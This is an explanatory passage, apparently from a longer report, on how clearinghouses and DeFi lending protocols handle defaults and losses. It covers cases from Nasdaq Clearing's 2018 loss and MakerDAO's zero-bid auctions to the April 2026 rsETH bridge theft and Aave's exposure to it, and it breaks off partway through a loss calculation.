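Initial margin was the layer that failed. Nasdaq based it on the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, then halved it on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. If the two positions had each required €50 million in margin, Aas would have paid €50 million in total. But he would lose money if the two prices moved apart. Nasdaq also required no extra margin for the size of his position, although the position made up a large part of a shrinking market. Under international guidance issued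 the year before, clearinghouses were supposed to be prudent in giving discounts for prices that move together.

The lower layers worked, and the fund was large enough to cover the loss from Aas's failure, which did not bring down another member. But Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer* reported that the energy companies and other firms in the market then had to refill the fund or face default themselves. A mutual fund of this kind protects members from a collapse by making them pay for losses caused by one another's mistakes and the clearinghouse's.

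Nasdaq responded by adding another €21.5 million of its own capital to the waterfall, according to Clarus' *Clearing House Disclosures 3Q 2018*. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, took more than two years to finish its investigation. Its *Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300* (2021) attributed the inadequate margin calls to an incorrect calculation and found that the clearinghouse had set its requirements for members' financial and operational capacity too low. These breaches of existing rules came to light only after the loss.

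### Archegos and nickel

Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's fortune, failed in March 2021. It had used swaps to make enormous bets on a few stocks, trading directly with several banks rather than through a clearinghouse. Each bank could see only its own part of the position. When the stocks fell, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and the banks lost more than $10 billion as they sold the shares they had bought as hedges. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

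Initial margin was again too low, but this time the dealers had no other layer of protection. If a dealer holds 10% margin on $10 billion of share swaps and has to sell its hedges at 30% below their old price, it loses $2 billion. The dealers had made much the same mistake with Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The new margin rules for uncleared swaps did not yet apply to firms of Archegos's size, and dealers did not have to report swaps on single shares to American trade repositories until that November. Archegos is therefore better evidence of how slowly the reforms arrived than of how well they work.

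The loss also affected the cleared market. Credit Suisse was a clearing agent, a member that gives clients access to a clearinghouse and guarantees their trades. After the loss, the client margin it handled fell sharply. Gadgil and colleagues found that clients that relied heavily on Credit Suisse reduced their cleared positions relative to clients that did not, rather than simply moving them to other agents. Some clients can therefore lose access to clearing even when the clearinghouse is sound. The effect was smaller for clients with several agents, but most have only one.

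A year later, the London Metal Exchange (LME) came close to several defaults at once. A Chinese steel group, Tsingshan, had bet heavily on a fall in the price of nickel, mostly through private contracts with banks that the exchange could not see. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the price up, and on 8 March 2022 it more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne. Some clearing members could not collect what their clients owed, so they might not have been able to pay their own margin calls.

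The exchange stopped trading and cancelled that morning's trades, so the waterfall was never used. The failure came earlier, in monitoring positions and in the members' ability to collect from their clients. Traders who had sold at the peak lost their profits. The effect was like cutting the winners' gains at the end of a waterfall, except that the exchange did it before using the defaulters' margin, its own capital or the members' fund. English courts later ruled the decision lawful. Cancelling the trades may have prevented a worse outcome, but it also taught traders that the published order of losses might not apply in a crisis.

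### When everyone needs cash at once

A clearinghouse can add to market stress even if it collects every payment. When prices become more volatile, its formula requires more initial margin, which members must provide within hours. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, margin calls at five large clearinghouses reached about $27 billion, five times the daily average of the previous year. If banks have to sell assets to pay, the sales can move prices further and trigger more margin calls.

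The spread of Covid-19 was a much larger test. Clearinghouses raised their initial margin requirements by about $300 billion during March 2020, according to a later estimate by international standard-setters, and on the worst day members had to pay about $140 billion of variation margin. Large clearinghouses got through the month without drawing on surviving members' funds. Outside the clearinghouses, however, firms of many kinds sold even US Treasury securities to raise cash, partly to meet margin calls. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about two months to steady the market.

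Variation margin and initial margin affect the supply of cash differently. Variation margin passes from losers to winners, so the money stays in the system, even if the winners are slow to lend it out. Initial margin stays locked up as collateral. A clearinghouse could reduce sudden margin calls by requiring more initial margin in quiet times, but hedging would then cost more every day.

British pension funds had the same problem in September 2022, though mostly on trades that did not go through a clearinghouse. Many had used swaps and borrowed money to increase their exposure to long-dated government bonds, known as gilts, whose value rises and falls with that of the pensions the funds owe. Suppose a fund had £100 million of its own and held £300 million of gilts. A rise in yields of one percentage point can cut a long-dated gilt's value by about a fifth, so the fund would lose about £60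 million and have to supply collateral or sell gilts to reduce its borrowing.

After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, long-term yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. So many funds had to sell gilts that their sales pushed yields higher. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion over the next two and a half weeks. Most of the pension schemes were solvent. Higher yields had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, often by more than their assets had fallen, but the schemes could not post that improvement as collateral.

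The funds' own reserve of cash and spare collateral was the layer that failed. Their exemption from clearing didn't help, because their lenders and swap dealers demanded collateral too.

Critics are largely right that margin turns credit risk into demand for cash. But without margin, the party owed money has only an unsecured claim, and AIG's failure showed the danger of demanding margin late. Regular margin calls make a firm cover its losses while they are still small. In 2020 and 2022, however, a central bank had to supply the cash when too many firms needed it at once. The private reserves are adequate for the failure of one or two firms, but the system still depends on public money in a general panic.

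### The cost of concentration

Clearinghouses have failed before. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three cases in fifty years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. In each, members missed margin calls after weeks of unusual volatility. The Hong Kong clearinghouse closed for four days, until the government put in HK$1 billion. A small firm's default can also cause losses for other members. In 2013 a minor Korean broker defaulted after a trading error, and the surviving members of its clearinghouse absorbed more than $40 million.

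None of those institutions was nearly as important as today's swap clearinghouses. A few clearinghouses handle most of the business, and for some products there is only one. They also depend on a small group of banks. In 2018 the five largest members supplied about half of the money set aside for credit derivatives and more than a third of that for interest-rate derivatives. Everyone else clears through the same banks. The Financial Stability Board found that five firms, all affiliated with banks, held over 80% of clients' margin for cleared interest-rate swaps in the United States, Britain and Japan. If one failed, its clients might struggle to find another firm willing to take them.

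Capital rules made this worse. The leverage ratio, a simple limit on a bank's size relative to its capital, took no account of the initial margin a client had posted. Under this rule, a bank could therefore need as much capital to guarantee a client that had posted ample margin as one that had posted none, which discouraged banks from offering the service. The Basel Committee relaxed this treatment in 2019.

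Stress tests suggest that clearinghouses could survive the defaults they are designed for. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) found that all three British clearinghouses had enough money set aside to cover the default of their two most damaging members in a severe market shock. That result excludes the extra cost of selling very large positions, which PostTrade 360 reported considerably raises the resources needed. The omission matters because the positions that caused the trouble at Nasdaq and the LME were both very large for their markets.

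The banks must also be able to meet the clearinghouses' demands. *The Impact of CCP Liquidity and Capital Demands on Clearing Members* (Heilbron and Tompaidis, 2025) models the demands that eleven clearinghouses would make on six large American financial firms under stress. The firms had enough resources, but the payments would fall due when their cash and capital were already under pressure. Because each firm belongs to several clearinghouses, one firm's default could affect many of them on the same day.

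A few clearinghouses are still easier to supervise than the many contracts between dealers that they replaced. A supervisor can now examine a clearinghouse's margin formula, test its reserves and fine it, although Nasdaq's case shows that the examination may come too late. The US securities regulator will also require clearing for many trades in Treasury securities by the end of 2026 and for loans secured by them by mid-2027. The Chicago Fed expects the swaps mandate to be a useful guide to what follows.

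## What safeguards did DeFi build for itself, and how do they work?

A DeFi lending protocol can't sue an anonymous borrower, so it depends on selling the collateral while it still covers the loan. Developers added most of DeFi's other safeguards after thefts and losses, though no law required them to.

### How a lending protocol keeps a loan covered

Aave, one of the largest lending protocols, measures the safety of each loan by its health factor. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula:

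health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) / debt

The liquidation threshold is the highest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach, and Aave's token holders set it for each kind of collateral. For ether it is 83%, according to *Designing On-Chain Options* (Bichuch and Feinstein, 2026). A new loan can be at most 80.5% of the ether's value, so even the largest loan starts slightly below the threshold.

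Suppose a borrower locks up $10,000 of ether and borrows $7,000. The health factor is 10,000 × 0.83 / 7,000, or 1.19. If ether falls by 16%, the collateral is worth $8,400 and the health factor drops to 0.996. Anyone can then repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount.

The liquidator earns that discount, which Aave fixed at 5% for ether in the period covered by *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi* (Tian and Zhu, 2025). A liquidator can repay at most half of a loan this size while the health factor is above 0.95, and all of it at 0.95 or below. By repaying half, or $3,500, the liquidator would receive about $3,680 of ether and earn $180 before fees. The borrower would be left with about $4,720 of ether against a debt of $3,500, which would raise the health factor to 1.12.

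A liquidator who repays all $7,000 receives about $7,370 of ether at a 5% discount, and the borrower's collateral is worth at least that much until the price has fallen 26%. Once the price has fallen more than 30%, the ether is worth less than the debt, so nobody gains by repaying the debt in full. Liquidators therefore have to act while the price is between 16% and 26% below its starting point. The borrower's spare collateral serves the same purpose as initial margin on a swap, but it is much larger because the protocol can't check anyone's credit.

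Anyone may liquidate a loan, but specialised bots carry out most liquidations. They need almost no money of their own because they can use flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void. Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* reports nearly 295,000 liquidations on Aave, worth over $3.3 billion.

Liquidation fails when the price falls too far before the bots act, which can happen if the blockchain is congested or the collateral is hard to sell. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes a model in which a protocol with $400 million of debt becomes undercollateralised within 19 days as the market for its collateral dries up. An empty pool can also hinder liquidation. During a crisis over a token called rsETH in April 2026, Aave's ether pools on five blockchains were almost empty. Liquidators who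 seized ether would have received only a receipt for it, which would have tied up their money, according to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026).

If bad debt builds up, the depositors who leave first still get all their money. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) notes that if a pool held only bad debt, the remaining lenders could not withdraw. Even a rumour of losses therefore gives depositors a reason to withdraw.

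Successful liquidations can also do harm. Bots usually sell the ether at once, which lowers its price and may make other loans eligible for liquidation. Tian and Zhu measured an average price drop of 0.054% for each Aave liquidation, but only 0.01% at MakerDAO, a protocol that auctioned its collateral. The average discount in MakerDAO's auctions was 1.8%, so it could cover the same debt by selling less ether. When the discount is fixed, bots compete by paying tips to have their transactions processed first, which doesn't help the borrower.

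Tian and Zhu's model suggests that auctions do better only when bidders can take part cheaply, and that they can worsen the fall in price when taking part is expensive. MakerDAO's auctions had already gone badly when few bidders took part.

### The DAO and the fork that reversed a theft

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose token holders voted on what to finance. On 17 June 2016, a thief began draining it through a function that let members split off with their share. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the flaw the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). The function sent ether before updating the member's balance, so the thief could call it again from inside the first call and collect the same ether many times in one transaction.

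Programmers had made this mistake before. Two days later, Buterin published *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), which listed known bugs, including the same mistake in an ether-backed token from Maker.

A delay in The DAO's code stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether immediately, but the fund had no effective way to use the time. On 20 July, Ethereum's developers rescued the money by introducing a fork, a new version of the blockchain's ledger that moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract. The thief held some of this ether, and friendly hackers had moved the rest to safety. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers ran the blockchain, were working on the new version. Anyone who objected could keep using the old ledger, where the theft was not reversed.

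The fork was closer to a government bailout than to insurance. It needed most of the miners to agree, and it worked because the stolen ether was still where the developers could find it. The theft would have been much harder to reverse if the thief had already sold the ether.

The theft had a more lasting effect on how programmers worked. In *Designing Safer Smart Contracts*, the software company ConsenSys credits The DAO with showing how badly projects needed high safety standards. ConsenSys consulted other Ethereum developers and wrote a guide to good practice that anyone could edit. One chapter, *Software Engineering Techniques*, starts from the principle that developers should "prepare for failure". It recommends delays on risky actions, daily limits on withdrawals, caps on early deposits, rewards for people who report bugs, and a switch that stops everything except withdrawals.

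The ConsenSys guide, like the swap dealers' 1985 dictionary of terms, came from practitioners, and nobody had to follow either one. But a dealer that rejected the common terms was harder for other dealers to trade with, while a programmer who ignored the guide could launch a protocol the next day and take deposits from anyone who trusted it.

### MakerDAO's zero-bid auctions

MakerDAO, now Sky, issues a stablecoin called Dai. A borrower locks collateral in an account called a Vault and receives newly created Dai. Under the rules in place in March 2020, if the collateral lost too much value, the protocol auctioned it to the highest bidder. It relied on firms and individuals called keepers, whose bots were supposed to bid against one another.

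On 12 and 13 March, as the pandemic hit financial markets, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours. So many people tried to move money that the network clogged and transaction fees jumped. About 1,200 Vaults went into liquidation and set off 4,447 auctions. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) found that only about four keepers were active. One, run by the Maker Foundation, had technical trouble for hours, and another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost nothing and won many of the auctions because nobody outbid them. ForkLog reported 1,462 zero-bid auctions, some for as much as 50 ether, and total losses of $8.325 million.

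The protocol and its borrowers shared the loss. Suppose a Vault held $15,000 of ether against a debt of $10,000. A proper auction would have repaid the debt and returned most of the remaining $5,000 to the borrower. If a keeper paid nothing for the ether, the protocol lost $10,000 and the borrower lost the other $5,000.

MakerDAO ended up about 5.4 million Dai short. ForkLog says it had a surplus of roughly $500,000 before the crash, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Its rules made the holders of its voting token, MKR, responsible for the gap. The protocol created 20,980 new MKR and sold them for 5.3 million Dai, which diluted existing holdings. Crowdfund Insider reported that one investor, Paradigm, bought 68% of the new tokens. The recapitalisation worked, but it depended on finding willing buyers after the loss.

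Borrowers did worse, receiving up to $2.5 million less collateral than they might have if the auctions had worked, and MakerDAO decided not to compensate them, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020).

MKR holders quickly changed the auction settings and accepted USDC, a dollar stablecoin, as collateral, so the protocol would depend less on ether. A year later, MakerDAO voted on a new auction system in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. In an example from MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module*, the last reported price is 1,000 Dai and the auction starts at 1,200. If the price drops below 720 or half an hour passes, the auction has to start again. A lone bidder could still wait for a lower price, but could no longer get the collateral for almost nothing.

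The new system also let bidders take the collateral, sell it elsewhere and pay MakerDAO from the proceeds, all in one transaction, so they could no longer run out of Dai. A cap limited how much collateral the protocol could auction at once. If something still went wrong, MKR holders could stop new auctions, or all auctions, without the usual waiting period.

These repairs dealt with the causes of the failure quite precisely, but only in one protocol. Other protocols could study the episode, though nothing obliged them to change their own auctions or keep a larger reserve.

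### The later layers and who pays for them

DeFi protocols have since combined several kinds of protection:

| Layer | Who pays for it | What it contributes after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The protocol | Nothing |
| Bug bounty | The protocol, if someone reports a real flaw | Nothing |
| Delay on upgrades | Users, who wait longer for repairs | Nothing |
| Emergency pause | Users, who may lose access for a time | It can stop the loss growing |
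| Outside risk manager | The protocol | Advice on new limits |
| Vault curator | Depositors, through fees | It can move the remaining money |
| Staked reserve | The protocol pays rewards, and stakers bear losses | Money, up to the size of the reserve |
| Mutual cover | Buyers pay premiums, and members bear claims | Money, if the mutual accepts the claim |

Only staked reserves and mutual cover provide money to absorb losses. *Axient* (2026), which proposes a credit system for prediction markets, makes a related distinction between liquidators, who carry out sales, and investors who agree to absorb losses, and notes that existing protocols do not always make this distinction clear. In March 2020, MakerDAO had keepers to carry out sales but almost no capital set aside to absorb losses.

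In an audit, an outside firm examines the code for flaws, usually before launch. The protocol chooses the firm and agrees what it will examine. ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0* audit report on MakerDAO's new auctions excluded the choice of settings, such as how fast the price should fall. A separate firm, Gauntlet, ran economic simulations, according to MakerDAO's *Maker Governance Votes on ETH and WBTC Collateral Integration with Liquidations 2.0*. A protocol that buys only a code audit may therefore still have reckless loan limits, even if its code is flawless.

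A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Ethereum's early programme offered up to 5 bitcoin for a major bug and up to 25 for a very severe one. Bounties let more people search for flaws than an auditor can assign, but an anonymous finder may be able to steal far more than the reward. Audits and bounties can also both miss the same flaw. The exchange protocol Balancer lost money to a rounding error despite numerous audits, large bounties and experienced developers, according to Sigma Prime's *Defensive Protocol Design*.

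Delaying an upgrade for several days gives users time to read it and withdraw if they object, but the same delay would let a thief keep exploiting a bug while the fix waited to take effect. Protocols therefore often give a small group the power to freeze activity at once. Aave's Guardian began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the April 2026 theft, but by then the thief had already borrowed against the stolen tokens. A pause power also requires users to trust the people who hold it, which DeFi was supposed to make unnecessary.

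Outside risk managers, such as Gauntlet and Chaos Labs, model how far prices might fall and recommend which tokens to accept and how much to lend against them. On Aave, a body called the Risk Steward can adjust some settings, including interest rates, without a full vote. Vault curators do a similar job for depositors by running pooled funds, also called vaults but unrelated to MakerDAO's, and choosing which loans to put the money into. On Morpho, for example, each lending market has its own liquidation threshold, so depositors rely on the curator to judge which markets are safe. Curators generally earn fees when the fund does well, while depositors bear its losses. Sigma Prime blames the collapse of the fund Stream Finance on a manager's negligence rather than faulty code.

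### How much money is waiting

Aave's staked reserve, Umbrella, pays people to deposit tokens that the protocol can take to cover borrowers' bad debt. In April 2026, the part that protected ether deposits in Aave's main Ethereum market held 23,507 ether, worth about $54 million. Depositors had about 2.58 million ether in that market, so this part of the reserve equalled 0.9% of the deposits it protected. It did not cover Aave's markets on other blockchains.

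Stakers can withdraw after a 20-day wait. When the rsETH crisis began, the owners of about 80% of the staked ether asked to withdraw. Aave's service providers recommended freezing the reserve to keep the money in place. But a frozen reserve would no longer pay depositors automatically, and token holders would have to vote on whether and how to use it.

Aave's treasury was larger, at $181 million, and could also have helped. However, $54 million of that was in Aave's own token, whose price would probably fall in the same crisis. The treasury also had other uses, so it was not a dedicated reserve for losses.

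Users can also buy their own protection. Nexus Mutual pools its members' capital and sells cover against failures such as a flaw in a smart contract. Members have discretion over claims, so a buyer can't be certain that the mutual will cover a particular loss. Placeholder's *Systemic Risk Mitigation in DeFi* explains that Nexus Mutual charges less when its risk assessors have more confidence in a protocol's security. Developers who want cheap cover for their users therefore have a reason to pay for good audits.

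Placeholder, an investment firm that owns a stake in Nexus Mutual, hopes that insurers will raise DeFi's standards as they once raised standards for buildings. American fire insurers helped to write common codes for sprinklers and wiring, and in 1905 a properly installed sprinkler system could cut a premium by 50–60%. This incentive depends on many people buying insurance, because developers lose little from a high premium if few of their protocol's users want cover. Insurers can also fail when they are most needed. Fires in Chicago and Boston in the 1870s bankrupted many of them, and a DeFi mutual that held its reserves in ether could face large claims while the price of ether was falling.

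### How the layers measure up

Loan liquidation is the DeFi safeguard closest to maturity. Bots have carried it out hundreds of thousands of times, including in falling markets, and MakerDAO rebuilt its version after a failure. The procedures for losses that liquidation does not prevent have been used far less. Umbrella's managers wanted to suspend its automatic payments in the first days of a serious crisis.

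DeFi's code also enforces duties unusually strictly, but mainly against borrowers. Once a borrower's health factor falls below 1, they can't delay liquidation by arguing with the lender or going to court. No comparable rule makes a protocol buy an audit, keep a reserve or compensate its users. In 2020, borrowers who had lost collateral through MakerDAO's faulty auctions had to ask its token holders for help.

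DeFi protocols share ideas about safeguards but have few common standards. Aave and Morpho calculate the health factor in much the same way but can set different thresholds for the same token. The ConsenSys guide gave programmers a shared set of methods but did not set a minimum that every protocol must meet.

Auditors and risk managers are outsiders, but the protocol usually pays them, so they are more like a property developer's engineer than a city inspector. Some may be very strict because their reputations depend on it. Still, a protocol that dislikes an auditor's findings or a risk manager's loan limits can look for another firm.

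DeFi has reserves set aside in advance, whereas the swap dealers of the 1990s had no shared reserve. But each DeFi reserve belongs to one protocol or covers only the users who bought protection, and Umbrella was small compared with the deposits it protected. DeFi has parts of all five features, but is weakest where one protocol's losses could spread to others.

### Why DeFi has no clearinghouse

Bichuch and Feinstein describe each DeFi protocol as its own clearinghouse, with separate collateral rules, liquidation methods and reserves. If a widely used token collapses, every protocol that accepted it as collateral has to bear its own losses, even if others have reserves to spare.

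DeFi lending protocols would gain less from a common clearinghouse than swap dealers did. Dealers owed one another money in both directions, so clearing could cancel much of it. DeFi borrowers owe money to a pool and have already posted collateral, which leaves little to cancel. The main benefit would be a shared fund for losses, which is the part of a clearinghouse that members have the least reason to join voluntarily.

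Suppose ten protocols agree to split all their losses equally. One of them starts lending against a risky token, which brings in an extra $5 million a year but adds $8 million a year to expected losses. On its own, the protocol would lose $3 million a year. With shared losses, it pays only $800,000 of the $8 million and gains $4.2 million. The other nine pay the remaining $7.2 million, and each has the same incentive to take on such risks.

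A clearinghouse controls this temptation through margin, the default waterfall and the threat of expulsion. It can also make its members pay more after a loss, as Nasdaq Clearing did in 2018. A smart contract, by contrast, can take only the tokens it already controls. If a DeFi protocol owed more, its token holders could vote against paying, and the other members might struggle to find anyone to sue.

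A fund shared by DeFi protocols would therefore need either a way to make its members pay or enough money locked up in advance. It would also need a say in each member's loan limits, which protocols use to compete for borrowers.

### Proposals for a decentralised substitute

Some designs are meant to avoid the problem by having everyone pay in advance. In 2019, staff at two German banks and a consultancy proposed an automated swap as an alternative to central clearing (Fries, Kohl-Landgraf and colleagues, *Implementing a financial derivative as smart contract*). The contract holds a cash buffer from each side and settles gains and losses at least once a day. If either buffer runs short, the contract ends. A party that fails to top up its buffer also loses a termination fee, which helps the other side pay for a replacement.

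This would prevent large debts from building up between the two parties, but it would not share losses. If interest rates jumped far enough in one day to exhaust a bank's buffer, the company with the $10 million swap would lose its protection just when it needed it and have to find a new swap in a turbulent market. The design might still need a trusted third party to supply prices.

Bichuch and Feinstein's proposal goes further towards sharing losses by using put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Suppose the borrower's $10,000 of ether consists of five ether at $2,000 each. The borrower buys options to sell all five at $1,600 each, and gives the lender both the ether and the options as collateral. The lender can exchange the five ether for $8,000 even if the market price falls to $500 per ether, because the sellers of the options have already locked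 up the money. The lender doesn't need an oracle to value this collateral, and a sudden fall in the price of ether can't trigger a liquidation.

The options have no expiry date. Instead, the amount of ether they cover shrinks steadily:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0)*e*^(–*qt*)

Here *N*(0) is the amount covered at the start, *q* is the daily rate of decline and *t* is the number of days. At the paper's illustrative rate of 0.3% a day, the options would cover 4.375 ether after about 44 days. That is worth $7,000 at the fixed price, just enough to repay the original loan without interest. Shortly before then, a liquidator could liquidate the loan like an ordinary one, unless the borrower had bought more options or repaid some of the debt.

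If many lending protocols and stablecoin issuers used these options, the same pool of sellers would absorb losses from all of them. Nobody would have to pursue members for payment after a crash. The options would also cost more as the risk grew or the pool's money ran low, so a protocol could not pass its risks on to the others for free.

The drawback is cost. Sellers must lock up $8,000 to guarantee $8,000, whereas a clearinghouse can protect a large market with a much smaller fund because it doesn't expect every member to fail at once. In the paper's simplest pricing example, when a tenth of the pool is in use, the borrower would pay about $800 for options on five ether, though it could later sell back whatever remained. Many borrowers would probably rather risk liquidation in a crash. The paper doesn't estimate whether sellers would profit, and it says the clearinghouse idea needs further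 study. Feinstein has filed a provisional patent application on parts of the work.

*Axient* takes a more cautious approach. It keeps lending pools separate so that one pool's debts do not pass directly to another, and in each pool, one class of investors takes losses before ordinary lenders do. Withdrawal queues are meant to reduce the advantage of withdrawing before others. An optional global reserve could share losses between pools.

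## What have repeated hacks changed in DeFi?

While those designs for sharing losses went unimplemented, thieves kept robbing protocols that had no shared fund to cover their losses. DeFi has had far more failures to learn from than the swaps market. If failures alone produced mature safeguards, losses should have fallen relative to the money at risk, and each large theft should have changed practice at other protocols.

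### Losses against value locked

The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis counted about $3.1 billion stolen from DeFi protocols in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. Most of the fall came from a smaller market. The value locked in DeFi dropped from more than $150 billion at the start of 2022 to about $40 billion at the end, and stayed near that level for most of 2023. Thieves therefore took very roughly 3% of the average value locked in 2022 and between 2% and 3% in 2023. Chainalysis found that DeFi losses stayed low over the next two years, even as value locked recovered.

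In April 2026 thieves took more than $605 million from at least twelve protocols in under 20 days, according to Galaxy Research (2026), part of the crypto company Galaxy Digital. Two thefts accounted for most of it.

Totals for the whole crypto industry look much worse, but they mix different kinds of business. Of the $8.7 billion counted as stolen in 2026 by mid-November, $6.3 billion came from Binance, a centralised exchange, meaning a company that holds its customers' tokens. A theft from an exchange is closer to a bank robbery than to the failure of a lending protocol. The remaining $2.4 billion may also include thefts outside DeFi. Even if all of it came from DeFi, it would be less than 3% of the $84 billion locked there at the end of October.

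So the rate of loss in 2026 was probably no worse than in 2022. It is hard to say more because one large theft can make up most of a year's losses.

### From faulty code to everything around it

The thief who drained The DAO in 2016 exploited a programming mistake, but many later thefts had nothing to do with code. In 2022 thieves took more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge after getting five of the nine keys that controlled it. On 1 April 2026 the trading protocol Drift lost $285 million when thieves obtained an administrator's key after six months of infiltration. The rsETH theft, 17 days later, went through a bridge whose code also worked as written. According to Galaxy Research, investigators provisionally linked both April thefts to the same North Korean group.

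The security firm Hacken found that about 77% of losses in the third quarter of 2026 came from parts of the system that lay outside audits, such as keys, suppliers and bridges. Audits may have made code safer and pushed thieves towards easier targets, or keys and bridges may simply offer larger sums. The percentage alone can't show which explanation is right, and Hacken sells security services, so it benefits if the problem looks broad. On either explanation, a protocol that spends most of its security budget on code review is now addressing the smaller source of losses.

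The code may not stay the safer part. Galaxy Research thinks better AI tools have already made attacks more frequent, because much of today's code predates AI models that could reason about it. It expects defenders to benefit later, as protocol teams repair or retire old systems and auditors adopt the same tools.

### What the evidence on audits can show

A raw comparison of losses at audited and unaudited protocols could understate or overstate how much audits help. Large protocols buy more audits and also hold more money for thieves to take, so audited protocols might lose more in total even if every audit helped. A careless team may skip the audit and also look after its keys badly, so its losses would make audits look more useful than they are.

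*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) tested five leading automated tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 8% of the attacks, which accounted for $149 million of the losses. All the preventable attacks used the same class of error as The DAO theft.

Years after The DAO was hacked, programmers had built good detectors for the kind of mistake behind that hack but had little that worked on other kinds. This suggests that the sector learned a narrow lesson from it. The gap in the tools doesn't show how well audits work as a whole, because human auditors find mistakes that tools miss.

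Audits also have limits that more skilled auditors could not remove. OpenZeppelin, which sells audits, says that a typical one checks the logic of a contract at one moment. It does not usually cover how the protocol has configured outside services, whether a single off-chain system could bring down the whole protocol, or what happens if such a system supplies false data. OpenZeppelin also sells the continuous reviews it recommends instead, but it has little reason to understate what audits cover, since it earns money from them, and its account closely fits the rsETH case.

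### Stream Finance's missing $93 million

Stream Finance had shown in November 2025 how a loss outside the code could spread between protocols. It took deposits, invested them in trading strategies and issued a token, xUSD, that was meant to hold its value in dollars. Early that month Stream disclosed that an outside manager had lost about $93 million of its assets, and it stopped withdrawals. xUSD soon lost more than three-quarters of its value.

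Other funds had accepted xUSD as collateral or lent to Stream directly. Analysts traced about $285 million of linked debt across several lending protocols. Some lending markets valued the token at a fixed price, so liquidations did not begin when its market price collapsed.

An auditor could have checked every line of Stream's contracts without learning what the outside manager was doing with the money. Anyone lending against xUSD needed to know which assets backed the token and who could lose them. Lenders faced the same questions about rsETH five months later.

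### Why Aave lent $93 against $100 of rsETH

Kelp DAO takes in ether and stakes it, which means locking it up to help secure the Ethereum blockchain in return for interest. It then pledges the same ether to secure other services for extra income. Depositors receive rsETH, a token that represents their share.

rsETH is a claim on ether, so its price normally follows ether's closely. If someone borrows ether against rsETH and the price of ether halves, the collateral and the debt both halve, and the loan stays covered. Aave therefore had a special mode for such pairs with much higher loan limits. In January 2026 it raised the limit for borrowing ether against rsETH from 72% of the collateral's value to 93%, according to Galaxy Research. Two competitors, SparkLend and Fluid, stayed at 72% and about 75%.

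The higher limit was valuable mainly to borrowers who wanted to loop. A looper deposits rsETH, borrows ether, exchanges the ether for more rsETH, deposits that and borrows again. With a loan limit *L*, the process can continue until

total collateral = own money / (1 – *L*)

At a 72% limit, someone who starts with $100 can build up $357 of rsETH against $257 of debt. At 93%, the same $100 supports $1,429 of rsETH and $1,329 of debt. If rsETH earns 3% a year and ether costs 2.5% to borrow, the looper's yearly profit rises from about $4 at the lower limit to almost $10 at the higher one. The higher limit also brings Kelp more deposits and Aave more interest.

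So several parties gained from a high limit, and the people who supplied the ether took the extra risk. Competition between tokens also pushed the limits up. Aave's *[ARFC] LRT and wstETH Unification*, a proposal from April 2025, recommended a 93% limit for borrowing another form of staked ether against rsETH, citing the need for a level playing field with two rival tokens. It said that Aave's risk advisers had approved.

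By 20 April 2026, borrowers in Aave's main Ethereum market owed about $1.16 billion of ether on 27 loans secured by rsETH. The three largest loans totalled $559 million, nearly half of that debt. Loans worth $818 million were within 5% of liquidation, a margin that was tolerable only while rsETH kept its backing.

### One verifier and a forged message

Kelp offered its rsETH token on about 20 blockchains through a bridge built on LayerZero, a service that carries messages between chains. When somebody returned a copy from another chain, a message to Ethereum released the original locked there.

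LayerZero let each issuer decide how many independent verifiers had to approve a message. Kelp required only one, run by the company behind LayerZero. LayerZero's guidance recommended several, but OpenZeppelin points out that single-verifier setups were common and appeared even in LayerZero's default reference material. Russo reports in *Aave Models $124M to $230M in Bad Debt From Kelp Exploit* that LayerZero and Kelp blamed each other for the configuration after the theft. Aave had accepted rsETH, which depended on that one verifier, in 11 of its 23 markets.

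At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026 the verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Only 223 tokens remained locked. Kelp paused its contracts 46 minutes later and stopped the thief from taking more.

Selling so many tokens at once would have crashed their price, so the thief pledged 89,567 of them as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million of ether and staked ether. Aave says it froze rsETH at about 19:00, some 85 minutes after the theft. Galaxy Research says the freeze came at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft.

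In its incident report, Aave correctly stressed that the event was external and that its contracts, price feeds and liquidations had worked as designed. But Aave's governance had chosen to accept the token and to lend 93% against it, and those decisions turned a theft from Kelp into a problem for people who had deposited ether with Aave. Chaos Labs, one of Aave's outside risk managers, had left twelve days earlier, but its departure can't explain a limit that Aave had raised in January.

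### The loss on a single loan

After the theft, 152,577 copies of rsETH were still circulating on blockchains other than Ethereum. Their only confirmed backing was the 40,373 tokens Kelp had recovered on Ethereum, so the remaining 112,204 copies had none.

If Kelp had shared the loss equally among all holders, the calculation would have been:

loss per token = 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204) = 112,204 / 741,893 = 15.12%

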